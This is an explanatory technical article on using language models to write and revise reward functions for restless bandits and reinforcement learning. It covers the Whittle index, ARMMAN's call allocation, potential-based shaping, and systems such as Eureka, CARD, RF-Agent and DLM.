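# Language models that design or adapt reward functions in bandit and multi-agent learning

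## Bandits, teams of agents and the rewards they learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote the reward formula by hand and rewrote it when the trained program behaved oddly. Recently, researchers have given part of this job to large language models, which can turn a plain-language request into a formula or a short program.

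Using language models to design rewards matters most where the people who know what they want are not programmers. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated a call service run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that supports pregnant women and new mothers. In the simulation, a typed request changes who gets a health worker's call. Whether the new calls match the request depends on the underlying learning problem and on how closely the reward tracks what the person wanted.

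### Bandits

The simplest such problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each round, a learner picks one of several options, or arms, and sees the reward for that arm only. It must therefore choose between trying an arm it knows little about (exploration) and returning to the one that has given the best rewards so far (exploitation). The idea goes back to William Thompson, who asked how to divide people between two treatments of unknown merit so that fewer would get the worse one (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*).

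The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the best option gives an average reward of 0.6 per round and a learner spends 100 rounds on one that averages 0.5, those rounds add 10 to its regret.

Bandit problems differ in how their payoffs are generated. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) distinguishes three types: stochastic bandits, whose payoff distributions are unknown but fixed; non-stationary bandits, whose distributions drift over time; and adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may set the payoffs. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a reader's recent searches before it recommends an article. The best arm can then differ from round to round, so regret compares the learner with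 the best policy instead of the best single arm.

### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

In the versions above, picking an arm does not change the arm itself, but in many real allocation problems an arm changes depending on whether it is picked. For example, a phone call may bring a mother back to a health programme, and she may drift away again if nobody phones. An older line of work therefore gives each arm a state. In its classic form, only the chosen arm changes state. Gittins and Jones found a simple optimal rule for that case, which computes a score for each arm from that arm alone and always picks the arm with the highest score. In the late 1980s, Peter Whittle let unpicked arms change state too. Such arms are called restless, and the simple rule is no longer optimal for them.

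Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, use a standard form of the restless bandit. There are $N$ arms, a horizon of $T$ rounds and a budget $K$. Each arm $i$ is in a state $s_i$, either 0 (bad) or 1 (good). Every round a planner observes all the states and sets an action $a_i$ for each arm, where 1 spends a unit of the resource on it and 0 leaves it alone, subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \le K.$$

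Arm $i$ then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_i(s, a, s')$, which depends only on that arm's state and action. A reward function $R_i(s)$ assigns a number to each arm's state, and the planner looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. The default is $R(s) = s$, which counts the arms in the good state.

The problem is hard even though the arms affect one another only through the budget. An exact solution has to consider every combination of states. With two states per arm, there are $2^N$ combinations, which is about a million for 20 mothers and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Better algorithms are unlikely to make the general case tractable, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved it PSPACE-hard even when the transitions are deterministic. Niño-Mora notes that they considered this far more convincing evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

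Whittle got around this by relaxing the budget so that it only has to hold on average. The relaxed problem splits into $N$ separate problems, one for each arm, in which the planner receives a subsidy $\lambda$ whenever it rests the arm instead of acting on it. Acting is better in every state when the subsidy is very low, and resting is better in every state when it is very high. The Whittle index of a state is the subsidy at which acting and resting are equally good. It measures how much an arm in that state gains from being picked, including later effects. To meet the real budget, the planner picks the $K$ arms with the highest indices each round.

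An arm's indices do not depend on the other arms, so the time needed to compute them grows only in proportion to the number of arms, as *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) points out. The method is a heuristic, and the index makes sense only if the arm is "indexable", meaning that if resting is best in a state at one subsidy, it remains best at any higher subsidy. Whittle conjectured that for indexable arms the loss per arm would vanish as the number of arms grew, but Weber and Weiss later found a counterexample. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) adds that indexability is often hard to verify. The planner also needs the transition probabilities, or an estimate of them, to compute the indices. Behari and colleagues instead train a neural-network policy in a simulator that keeps the probabilities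 hidden from it.

### Two mothers and one call

For example, a single round might have two arms, mothers A and B, and one available call. A call would raise A's chance of engaging with the programme from 0.2 to 0.6, and B's from 0.3 to 0.5.

| | Chance without a call | Chance with a call | Gain under reward $s$ | Gain when B's group earns $3s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
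| Mother B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With only one round, the Whittle index equals the gain from calling. For A, resting with the subsidy is worth $0.2 + \lambda$ and calling is worth 0.6, so the two break even at $\lambda = 0.4$. Under the default reward, A gets the call, and expected total engagement is 0.6 from A plus 0.3 from B, or 0.9.

Suppose a health worker asks to prioritize B's group, and the new reward function is $3s$ for its members. B's weighted gain is 0.6 against A's 0.4, so the call goes to B. Expected total engagement falls to $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$, but the expected value of the new reward is higher, at $0.2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 1.7$ compared with $0.6 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.5$ for calling A.

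Any weight below 2 leaves the call with A, where it would have gone without the request, and any weight above 2 moves it to B. With thousands of arms, the allocation changes in smaller steps, but it is still hard to guess from the formula who will get the calls. Verma and colleagues give this as a reason people find reward functions slow and difficult to write by hand.

### The reward is not the objective

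Whether the fall from 0.9 to 0.7 was a mistake depends on the task objective, meaning what people want achieved. The reward function can't be used to decide this, because the policy did exactly what it was rewarded for. If the health worker wanted B's group to catch up, the weight worked, because B's chance of engaging rose from 0.3 to 0.5. If she wanted as many mothers as possible to engage and thought that prioritizing B's group would achieve this, the new reward made the outcome worse.

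Behari and colleagues keep the two apart in their notation. The policy trains on a reward function $R$. A separate function $F$ scores the finished policy against the request, and the design problem is to find the reward whose best policy does best on $F$:

$$\max_R F(\pi^{R*}), \quad \text{where } \pi^{R*} \text{ is the optimal policy for } R.$$

They do not assume that $F$ is available during training, and use it only to evaluate policies at test time. This is realistic because a health worker can usually tell whether an allocation is what she meant, but if she could write $F$ down beforehand, she would need a language model much less.

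*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as a policy doing well on the reward it trains on, often called the proxy, but poorly on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a formal definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

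The example of the two mothers fits this definition if the true reward is total engagement and the reference policy is to call A, since 0.7 is less than 0.9. A sensible-looking weight and a planner that correctly maximised the resulting reward were enough to cause this, without any bug or loophole.

### Several agents learning at once

Papers on restless bandits often call the arms "agents", although a single planner makes all the decisions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent chooses its own actions and learns. The standard model is the stochastic game, which has a shared state, a set of actions for each of $n$ agents, transition probabilities that depend on all the agents' actions, and a reward function $R_i$ for each agent. These reward functions can be the same for every agent, as they might be for a team of robots, or different, as they would be for traders in a market.

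When several agents learn at once, each one faces a changing environment, because the same action in the same state can lead to a different result after the others change their behavior. An agent could instead learn the value of every combination of the agents' actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations.

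Success is also harder to define. Agents with separate rewards cannot always all get their maximum reward at once, so researchers usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and agents that learn independently may settle on a poor one.

### When extra reward is safe

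Designers often add to the original reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. The added reward can teach the wrong behaviour. In a much-cited case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle towards a goal and gave it a bonus for making progress. The program learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it looks. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the additional reward

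$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the rate at which the learner marks down future reward. (This $F$ is the customary symbol for the shaping reward and has nothing to do with the objective $F$ above.) When the extra rewards along a path are discounted and added up, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Every course of action from that state therefore shifts by the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and their ranking stays the same. Riding in a circle earns no net bonus.

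For a single agent, this guarantees that the optimal policy with the extra reward is also optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, such as a bonus of five points for reaching a doorway, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the problem.

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the shaping terms cancel for the remaining agent as before, so its best response does not change. The game's Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive shaping. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it alters what they explore.

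Devlin and Kudenko's experiment shows how much shaping can affect which outcome agents reach. Two agents play a game in which the first agent can take a safe route with a reward of 9, or a risky one with a reward of 10 if both then choose the same action and -10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. One that favoured the mismatched state lowered it to 0%, but the agents fell back on the safe route, which is still an equilibrium of the original game. The agents learned to miscoordinate, which is not an equilibrium of the original game, only when the researchers replaced the potential with ordinary bonuses, including 30 points for entering the mismatched state.

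Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, as long as the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited that state. This matters if something keeps rewriting the potential.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help the health worker, because she wants a different allocation and the method is designed to keep the best policy the same. Tripling the reward for B's group changes the best policy, so no potential function could reproduce that change. The theorem is useful when the original reward is right but learning is slow. When priorities have changed, somebody has to check the resulting policy against the objective.

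### Where a language model can come in

A 2024 taxonomy by Cao and colleagues, summarised in *MIRA* (2026), lists four roles for language models in reinforcement learning: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. Reward design covers several activities.

A language model can write a reward program before training starts. Given the request and a description of the available data, it returns code such as the $3s$ rule. Training then needs no further calls to the model, and a person can read the code. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) counts both as advantages, but warns that the first version may be buggy or not very good.

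A language model can also supply or interpret reward values during learning. Bouneffouf and Feraud (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models*, give the example of a customer-service chatbot whose users type "That wasn't helpful" or "Great answer!". The language model turns each remark into a number that a bandit algorithm learns from. The model's judgement thus enters the training data directly, and Chen and colleagues caution that biases and inconsistencies in language feedback can distort the bandit's long-run behaviour.

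The model can also revise the reward between rounds of training, based on how policies trained on its earlier versions performed. In Eureka (2023), the model both writes the initial reward code and revises it this way. How well revision works depends a good deal on what the model is shown. *RDA* (2026) argues that very different failures can produce similar scores, so the model cannot tell what went wrong. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier systems for giving the model evidence about training outcomes but leaving it to work out which incentive caused the problem.

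In all three cases another algorithm still chooses the action, whereas in some other systems the language model picks the arm itself. Asked about the two mothers, such a model would read their details and answer "call B", without a reward function that anyone could inspect or an index rule to compare the gains. Behari and colleagues had the model write rewards partly for this reason, arguing that a restless-bandit planner allocates resources in a more principled way than direct model output would. Some evidence also supports caution about letting the model pick. Chen and colleagues' survey cites experiments by Hazime and colleagues in which a model choosing arms from a written history drifted at random and could mistake short-term fluctuations for lasting trends. The survey also describes a hybrid called TS-LLM, which belongs with the reward methods because its language model predicts each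 arm's reward and Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, chooses the arm.

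## How a language model writes and revises reward code

Most systems that use a language model to write rewards run some version of the same loop:

1. The system gives the model a description of the task and the variables a reward may use, such as the position of an object.
2. The model writes several candidate rewards, each a short program.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate.
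4. The system measures how well each policy performs the task.
5. The model reads a report on the results and writes new candidates.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out, and the system keeps the best reward found.

Behari and colleagues use this loop for their simulated call service, and other researchers have adapted it to teams of agents in the cooking game Overcooked. Researchers developed the loop mostly in robot simulators, where a few lines of code can check whether a door is open or a block is in the bucket.

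As set out earlier, the aim is to find the reward $R$ whose policy does best on the task objective $F$. In practice, $F$ scores the policy that the learning algorithm reaches in a fixed amount of training, which may be far from the best policy for $R$. A good reward therefore has to be learnable as well as correct. A reward of 1 for an open door and 0 otherwise is correct, but a robot that never opens the door by accident learns nothing from it. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) trained policies on the success signal alone in ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, and the average success rate was 1.4%. The language model is mostly used to write a dense reward, one that rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal.

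### From Text2Reward to Eureka

In *Text2Reward* (2023), an early version of the loop, the model wrote a dense reward from a compact summary of the environment, then revised the code using people's comments on the results. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards learned about as well as those trained on expert-written ones, or better.

A month later, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person with an automatic report. Their system asks GPT-4 for rewards that return each named term separately as well as the total. For a simulated humanoid that had to run as fast as possible, one of its rewards amounted to this:

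```python
def reward(forward_speed, torso_height):
    speed_term = exp(forward_speed / 1.0)
    posture_term = exp(torso_height / 1.0)
    total = speed_term + posture_term
    return total, {"speed": speed_term, "posture": posture_term}
```

The number under each variable, called a temperature, sets how sharply the term responds. During training, Eureka records the value of every term and the task score at regular intervals and puts these lists into the next prompt, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. In this case, the speed term climbed from about 1 to about 200, while the posture term stayed near 3.3. The prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly moves, because the learner evidently cannot improve it.

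GPT-4 raised the speed temperature to 5 and the posture temperature to 10, and added a penalty for using energy. A speed that used to earn 200 now earns about 2.9, and a height that used to earn 3.3 now earns about 1.1. The posture term is flatter than before, but the speed term is no longer so much larger. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search, so it is hard to tell which of the edits helped, or whether the gain was luck.

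The model's explanation of an edit can also be wrong. In another of the published examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. Above a threshold of 5, the penalty was $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$, where $\omega$ is the angular speed. This is close to 1 just above the threshold and almost zero at a speed of 6, so the fastest spinning is barely penalized. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Because the loop keeps whatever scores well, readable code helps catch such mistakes only if someone reads it.

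Reflection seems to help overall. When Ma and colleagues reduced the report to the task score alone, the average result on their nine general robot tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complicated robots.

The full test of Eureka covered 29 simulated tasks and compared its rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers. The Eureka paper reports that Eureka outperformed these expert rewards on 83% of tasks. In the paper's breakdown, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine general tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the reported figure appears to count ties as wins.

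Eureka also reports an average normalized gain of 52%. On this scale, 0 is the result of training on the task score itself and 1 is the result of the expert reward. The paper limits each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were extreme. One reward for opening a cabinet scored almost 12. The limit keeps such scores from dominating the average, but it also counts any reward that did worse than the raw task score as 0. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the expert rewards.

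### Counting the training runs

The loop takes a lot of compute because nobody can tell from a reward program how well the trained policy will do, so every candidate that executes needs its own training run. Eureka draws 16 candidates in each of 5 rounds, or 80 runs per search. Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times per task to avoid getting stuck with a poor starting point, then trained the final reward five more times to measure it. The total is about 405 runs per task, slightly fewer if some programs crash.

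One search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors because its simulator speeds up training by as much as a thousandfold. The same search would be impractical with a slower simulator. Even with fast simulation, Li and colleagues needed 23 to 134 minutes per candidate on the two-handed tasks, with an average of an hour. At that rate, 128 candidates take about 128 hours of training, although several can run in parallel.

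The language model costs very little by comparison. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model calls for an 80-candidate Eureka search on a four-legged robot cost 18 cents.

These systems train each candidate only once because using five seeds per candidate would raise a single search from 80 runs to 400. But with one run each, the best of many candidates may have scored well partly because of a lucky seed. This is a selection bias, so the winner needs a separate check later.

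### What the model sees and how many candidates it writes

Eureka's prompt contains the environment's source code, without any existing reward code. A script extracts only the code that computes the robot's observations, which keeps the prompt short and withholds the simulator's internal workings. Using source code saves people from writing a description for every new task, but the code must expose the right variables. A written summary of the environment takes more work, but its author can explain each variable's meaning and data type.

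*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, which gives the model an outline of the environment with comments and type labels. With CARD, 12% of the model's programs failed to run. The rate was 17% for Eureka and 48% for Text2Reward, often because the program used a variable that did not exist. The comparison is uneven, since the figures for CARD and Eureka include revised programs while Text2Reward's covers only first attempts. An older method called L2R had the lowest rate, 6%, because its model only fills in numbers for reward functions that people have already written. That restriction also limits L2R, which did much worse than Eureka on the complicated robots in Ma and colleagues' tests.

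A large batch protects against broken code. If half of all programs fail, the chance that 16 independent ones all fail is 1 in 65,536. CARD gets similar protection with fewer programs by generating one candidate at a time, running it briefly and requesting another if it crashes. A batch also lets the model try different ideas, but beyond some point, revising candidates helps more than enlarging the batch. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than one round of 32.

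More revision can also make a reward worse. Sun and colleagues tried one, two and three rounds of revision. The third round helped on hard tasks such as unlocking a door, but made the results considerably worse on two other tasks, including turning a tap. They suspect that the model was spoiling rewards that were already good. A system should therefore keep its best reward so far instead of its latest.

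A person can write the first reward instead of the model. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from expert-written rewards, the result beat both the expert reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they selected for this test. On a kettle-pouring task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

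### Judging behaviour without a score

Eureka needs a numerical score to choose between candidates. When there isn't one, a person can judge the behaviour. Ma and colleagues tried this with the running humanoid, replacing the automatic report with a person's comments in plain language on how it moved. The resulting policy ran a bit more slowly, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the one Eureka had trained for speed alone. They sampled only one candidate per round in this experiment because a person had to watch every result.

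CARD uses a cheaper test, which Sun and colleagues call trajectory preference evaluation. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at the task. After the first reward has produced a trained policy, the system collects its successful and failed attempts. It then applies each revised reward to these old records and checks whether the successes earn more than the failures:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \bar r(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \bar r(\tau),$$

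where $\bar r(\tau)$ is the discounted reward of attempt $\tau$ divided by its number of steps. The division matters because an attempt usually ends when it succeeds. Leaving discounting aside, a robot that succeeds in 50 steps at 0.6 per step collects 30, while one that fails for 200 steps at 0.3 per step collects 60. The total favours the failure, but the average correctly favours the success.

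The strict inequality would reject a reward if even one attempt were ranked out of order, so in practice CARD requires only that the order be right more than 80% of the time. If a reward fails this test, the system skips the training run and reports to the model how often successes earned more than failures, and details of two attempts. With two rounds of revision, CARD matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, and at most one training run per candidate.

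The test is a fairly permissive filter. A reward given only for success passes it perfectly, even though a robot may learn nothing from that reward. The test also depends on the attempts collected so far, and if none has succeeded, there is nothing to compare. Someone or something must still label each attempt as a success or a failure. Labeling is easy for a door task but much harder for a month of health calls, where success depends on whether the right people benefited.

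### Searching with fewer wasted runs

Eureka carries only the best reward function from each batch into the next prompt. Much of the later work tries to learn more from the runs already completed.

RF-Agent arranges the candidates in a tree, in which each reward branches into its revisions. Choosing which one to revise next is itself a kind of bandit problem, and Gao and colleagues adapt a standard rule for it. Starting at the root, the system repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

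$$\tilde Q + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right).$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is a rescaled score that rises if any descendant does well, $N$ counts visits, and $v$ reflects the model's own estimate of how promising the reward is. The square-root term favours branches the search has rarely tried. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on, so the search explores more at first and later concentrates on refining the best rewards. The model then edits the reward in several ways, such as changing its terms, adjusting their weights or borrowing parts from other high-scoring rewards.

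With 80 candidates each on seven tasks, RF-Agent's average normalized score was 1.70 against Eureka's 0.63 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewards, and 2.68 against 2.00 with the stronger GPT-4o. The cabinet task distorts these averages, which have no upper limit, because the expert reward there barely improves on the raw task score. Without that task, averages calculated from the published figures are about 1.25 against 0.83 for the smaller model and 1.34 against 1.19 for the larger one. The tree search still helps, but much less with the stronger model. A search took about 9 hours on four RTX 3090 graphics processors, and about 40 hours on the two-handed tasks, which used 512 candidates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reduce the number of training runs.

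R\*, published in 2025, chooses a reward's terms and their numerical values in separate stages, whereas Eureka changes both in a single edit. R\* evolves the reward's structure by adding, removing or improving terms and by exchanging modules between rewards. It tunes the numerical values using several language-model critics that judge which behaviour is better.

Li and colleagues let an agent, a language model that can run commands and open files, choose the search strategy. Before writing new candidates, the agent can look through every earlier reward, training curve and error message, and it keeps notes on possible causes of failure. They wanted to waste fewer candidates. In runs of a tree search on seven two-handed tasks, 77% of the candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt. A separate program trains the policies and records the scores, which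 the agent cannot alter. A fixed schedule also determines when the agent should abandon its current approach and start afresh, because it might otherwise keep refining the same reward.

They compared the methods on ten two-handed tasks, with 128 candidates per task and the same language model throughout.

| Method | What informs the next candidate | Average success rate | Tokens read per candidate |
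|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with full records | Whatever it chooses to open | 0.918 | 176,961 |
| Eureka | Best reward of the last batch | 0.792 | 3,919 |
| RF-Agent | Up to four rewards from the tree | 0.707 | 10,783 |
| R\* | Best reward overall, or two high-ranking ones | 0.640 | 3,391 |

The agent leads Eureka by about 13 percentage points, and halfway through its budget it had already passed the final average of every other method. It reads about 45 times as much text per candidate as Eureka, which is probably worthwhile when a training run takes an hour. Its advantage was largest in running a power grid, where feedback is sparse, and disappeared in traffic control, where the learner sees delays at every step. The advantage also depends on the model, and one without step-by-step reasoning achieved almost nothing.

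In this test, RF-Agent and R\* both did worse than Eureka. Li and colleagues had to write their own version of R\* because no code was available. It scored zero on one task, but it would trail Eureka even without that task. RF-Agent's result conflicts with the gains Gao and colleagues measured. The two tests used different language models, and RF-Agent had a quarter as many candidates here as in its own two-handed experiments. Eureka also worked in batches of 4 instead of 16, which gave it more rounds of revision. A ranking from one such test is weak evidence about the ranking in another, particularly since each search used a single training seed.

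*R²E* (2026) gives the model separate roles for exploring new rewards and for cautiously refining good ones, with a shared pool of the best candidates. It leaves open how to learn from failed rewards and when to stop searching. A stopping rule would directly affect how many resources a search uses, because most of these systems use a fixed budget.

### Rewards built from subtasks

Another way to save training runs is to ask the model for something easier to get right. In Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, the model splits a long task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then writes one function that identifies the current step and another, $\Phi(s)$, that measures overall progress in state $s$. The reward is the change in progress plus a bonus for finishing:

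$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{bonus if } s_{t+1} \text{ is a success}.$$

The first two terms are the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, with progress as the potential. The best policy is therefore the same as for the success bonus alone, whatever the model writes for $\Phi$, although a poor progress function can slow or stall learning. Eureka's free-form rewards lack this guarantee, so they depend heavily on testing.

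A single model call writes both the plan and the progress function, with no search over candidates, so only the final policy is trained. Zhang and colleagues repeated this training with five seeds. Their main comparison is with Text2Reward, expert-written rewards and ELLM, which rewards actions that resemble a model-written plan. It does not include Eureka, so it does not directly measure any gain over that method. On two long tasks, including picking an object out of a hole, the new method succeeded almost every time, while the others' success rates stayed below 15%.

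The method needs a reliable test of success. Like all potential-based shaping, it cannot fulfill a request that changes the goal itself, such as the health worker's.

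## From a health worker's request to a restless bandit reward

Behari and colleagues built the Decision-Language Model (DLM), which runs much the same loop as Eureka but without a ready-made score, since none exists for a health worker's new priorities. The language model instead receives data on how the benefit of each candidate reward was divided among groups of mothers, and picks the candidate that best fits the request.

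### ARMMAN's calls and why priorities change

ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages of one to two minutes, matched to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women to answer questions, sort out practical problems and encourage them to keep listening. An undated article on the AI research website AIhub reports about 200,000 enrolled mothers and about 1,000 calls a week, or one call for every 200 mothers.

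In April 2022, ARMMAN began using a restless bandit named SAHELI to choose which mothers to call. SAHELI had reached more than 350,000 mothers when the research project ended in summer 2025. Each round is a week, and a mother is in the good state, "engaged", if she listens to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds. The reward is the default $R(s) = s$ for every mother. In field trials, calls chosen this way slowed the decline in engagement.

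The mothers SAHELI selects may not include those a local health worker is worried about. Priorities also shift when the programme enters a new region, the enrolled population changes, or experts identify a group at higher risk. Behari and colleagues intend DLM for extra calls set aside for underserved groups. Every mother would still receive the automated messages and be able to request a call through a free phone line.

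### From a sentence to a line of code

DLM's prompt has three parts. A health worker has to write only the first, a request such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution".

The second part is a numbered list of yes-or-no features covering each mother's age bracket, language, education, income bracket and preferred call time, who owns the phone she uses, and which organisation registered her. Feature 11, for example, is 1 if the mother is between 51 and 60. The data contain 43 features, but Behari and colleagues hid seven sensitive ones from the model. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion.

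The third part explains how to write the code. The model must return a single line of Python whose value is always positive and increases with the mother's state, along with a short explanation. The prompt includes a worked example and, after the first round, the best earlier attempt.

Behari and colleagues describe the resulting rewards as weighted sums:

$$R(s, z) = w \cdot \phi(s, z) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s, z).$$

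Here $s$ is the mother's state and $z$ her features. Each $\phi_j$ is 1 if some condition holds, such as "engaged and aged 51 to 60", and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$, which can't be negative, is the reward for meeting that condition. For the request about the oldest mothers, the researchers' own reward and two that the model wrote look like this:

| Reward | Formula | Engaged week, oldest group | Engaged week, anyone else | Ratio |
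|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | $0.1s + 2s \times \text{oldest}$ | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Model, before reflection | $0.6s + 0.4s \times \text{oldest}$ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Model, after reflection | $s + 0.2s \times \text{oldest}$ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The model found the right feature at once. Changing the weights then moved its reward further from Behari and colleagues' own, although they present the change as a refinement. Only the ratio of the weights affects the best policy, since multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. That ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.2, while in their reward it is 21. The model's version may still fit the request better, because the request was for a slight focus and a ratio of 21 gives a much stronger one.

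All 16 of the researchers' rewards use the weights 0.1 and 2, and so does the worked example in the published prompt. A model that copied the example's weights would only need to find the right features and combine them correctly to match the reference exactly. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of choosing weights than of choosing features.

### Training a policy and dividing up the benefit

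DLM trains a neural-network policy on each candidate with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that shifts a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected while keeping each change small. It relaxes the budget much as Whittle did, but charges a price $\lambda$ for calling instead of paying a subsidy for resting. For a single mother, the value of action $a$ is

$$Q(s, a, \lambda) = R(s, z) - \lambda c_a + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the next state}],$$

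where $c_a$ is the cost of the action and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The system learns the price along with the policy so that the number of calls fits the budget. Training lasts for 500 simulated steps per mother.

DLM then runs the trained policy and works out, for each group $g$,

$$P(g) = \frac{\text{engaged weeks of mothers in } g}{\text{engaged weeks of all mothers}}.$$

The outcome distribution is the full list of these shares, by age, income, language and so on. In the reflection step, the language model receives the request and each candidate's code and outcome distribution, and replies with the number of the best candidate.

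In one published run for the oldest mothers, the first candidate gave a bonus to everyone over 30, and the second only to those over 40. Women aged 51 to 60 had 28.2% of the engaged weeks under the first and 31.7% under the second, and the model chose the second. (Such a large share for women in their fifties is odd in a maternal health programme and may point to errors in the registration data.)

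A health worker can read the same list, which makes it easier to catch a bad choice. But the shares can be misleading because a group's share can rise even if nobody in it gains anything. If a group has 30 of 100 engaged weeks and everyone else loses a total of 10 weeks under a new reward, the group's share rises from 30% to 33%. The shares within each category add up to 100%, so one group's share can rise only if another's falls. Verma and colleagues treat such conflicts as a separate problem in *Balancing Act*.

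The list also reports each feature separately. When the request was to favour middle-aged Marathi speakers, the chosen reward gave 83% of engaged weeks to Marathi speakers and 84% to women aged 31 to 50. The request was for women who were both, and their share could have been anywhere from 67% to 83%.

### How many trials a search would need

Behari and colleagues also argue theoretically that a model can find good weights this way. They assume that an ideal reward exists, with weights $w^*$, and that the model uses general knowledge to pick the relevant features. It then tries weights from a coarse grid, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and rates the outcome distribution each choice produces.

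With three relevant features and five possible weights for each, there are $5^3 = 125$ combinations. The search is shorter if the rating is monotone, meaning it never falls when weights move closer to their ideal values. The model can then choose one weight at a time, trying up to five values and keeping the best before moving to the next, so $5 + 5 + 5 = 15$ trials are enough. According to Proposition 1 in their paper, a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can carry out such a search. The number of trials grows with the number of features times the number of values, rather than exponentially.

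The proposition proves that some transformer could do this, but not that Gemini or any other trained model does. It also assumes that the model has found the right features and can rate each outcome consistently, whereas in DLM the model only picks the best of a few candidates.

The monotonicity assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose two groups each have an ideal weight of 1. Weights of 10 and 10 produce the same best policy as weights of 1 and 1, so they lead to the same outcomes and get the same top rating. Weights of 10 and 1 are equally far from the ideal for the first group and closer for the second. Under monotonicity, they must therefore get the top rating too, even though the first group now counts ten times as much as the second. Someone who rates only the outcomes would have to overlook the difference the health worker cares about to satisfy the assumption.

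Fixing one weight in advance solves this problem, but the limited number of calls causes another. If the request is to favour both the youngest and the oldest mothers, raising the weight for the youngest brings that weight closer to its ideal value but may take calls away from the oldest. A sensible judge might then rate the result lower.

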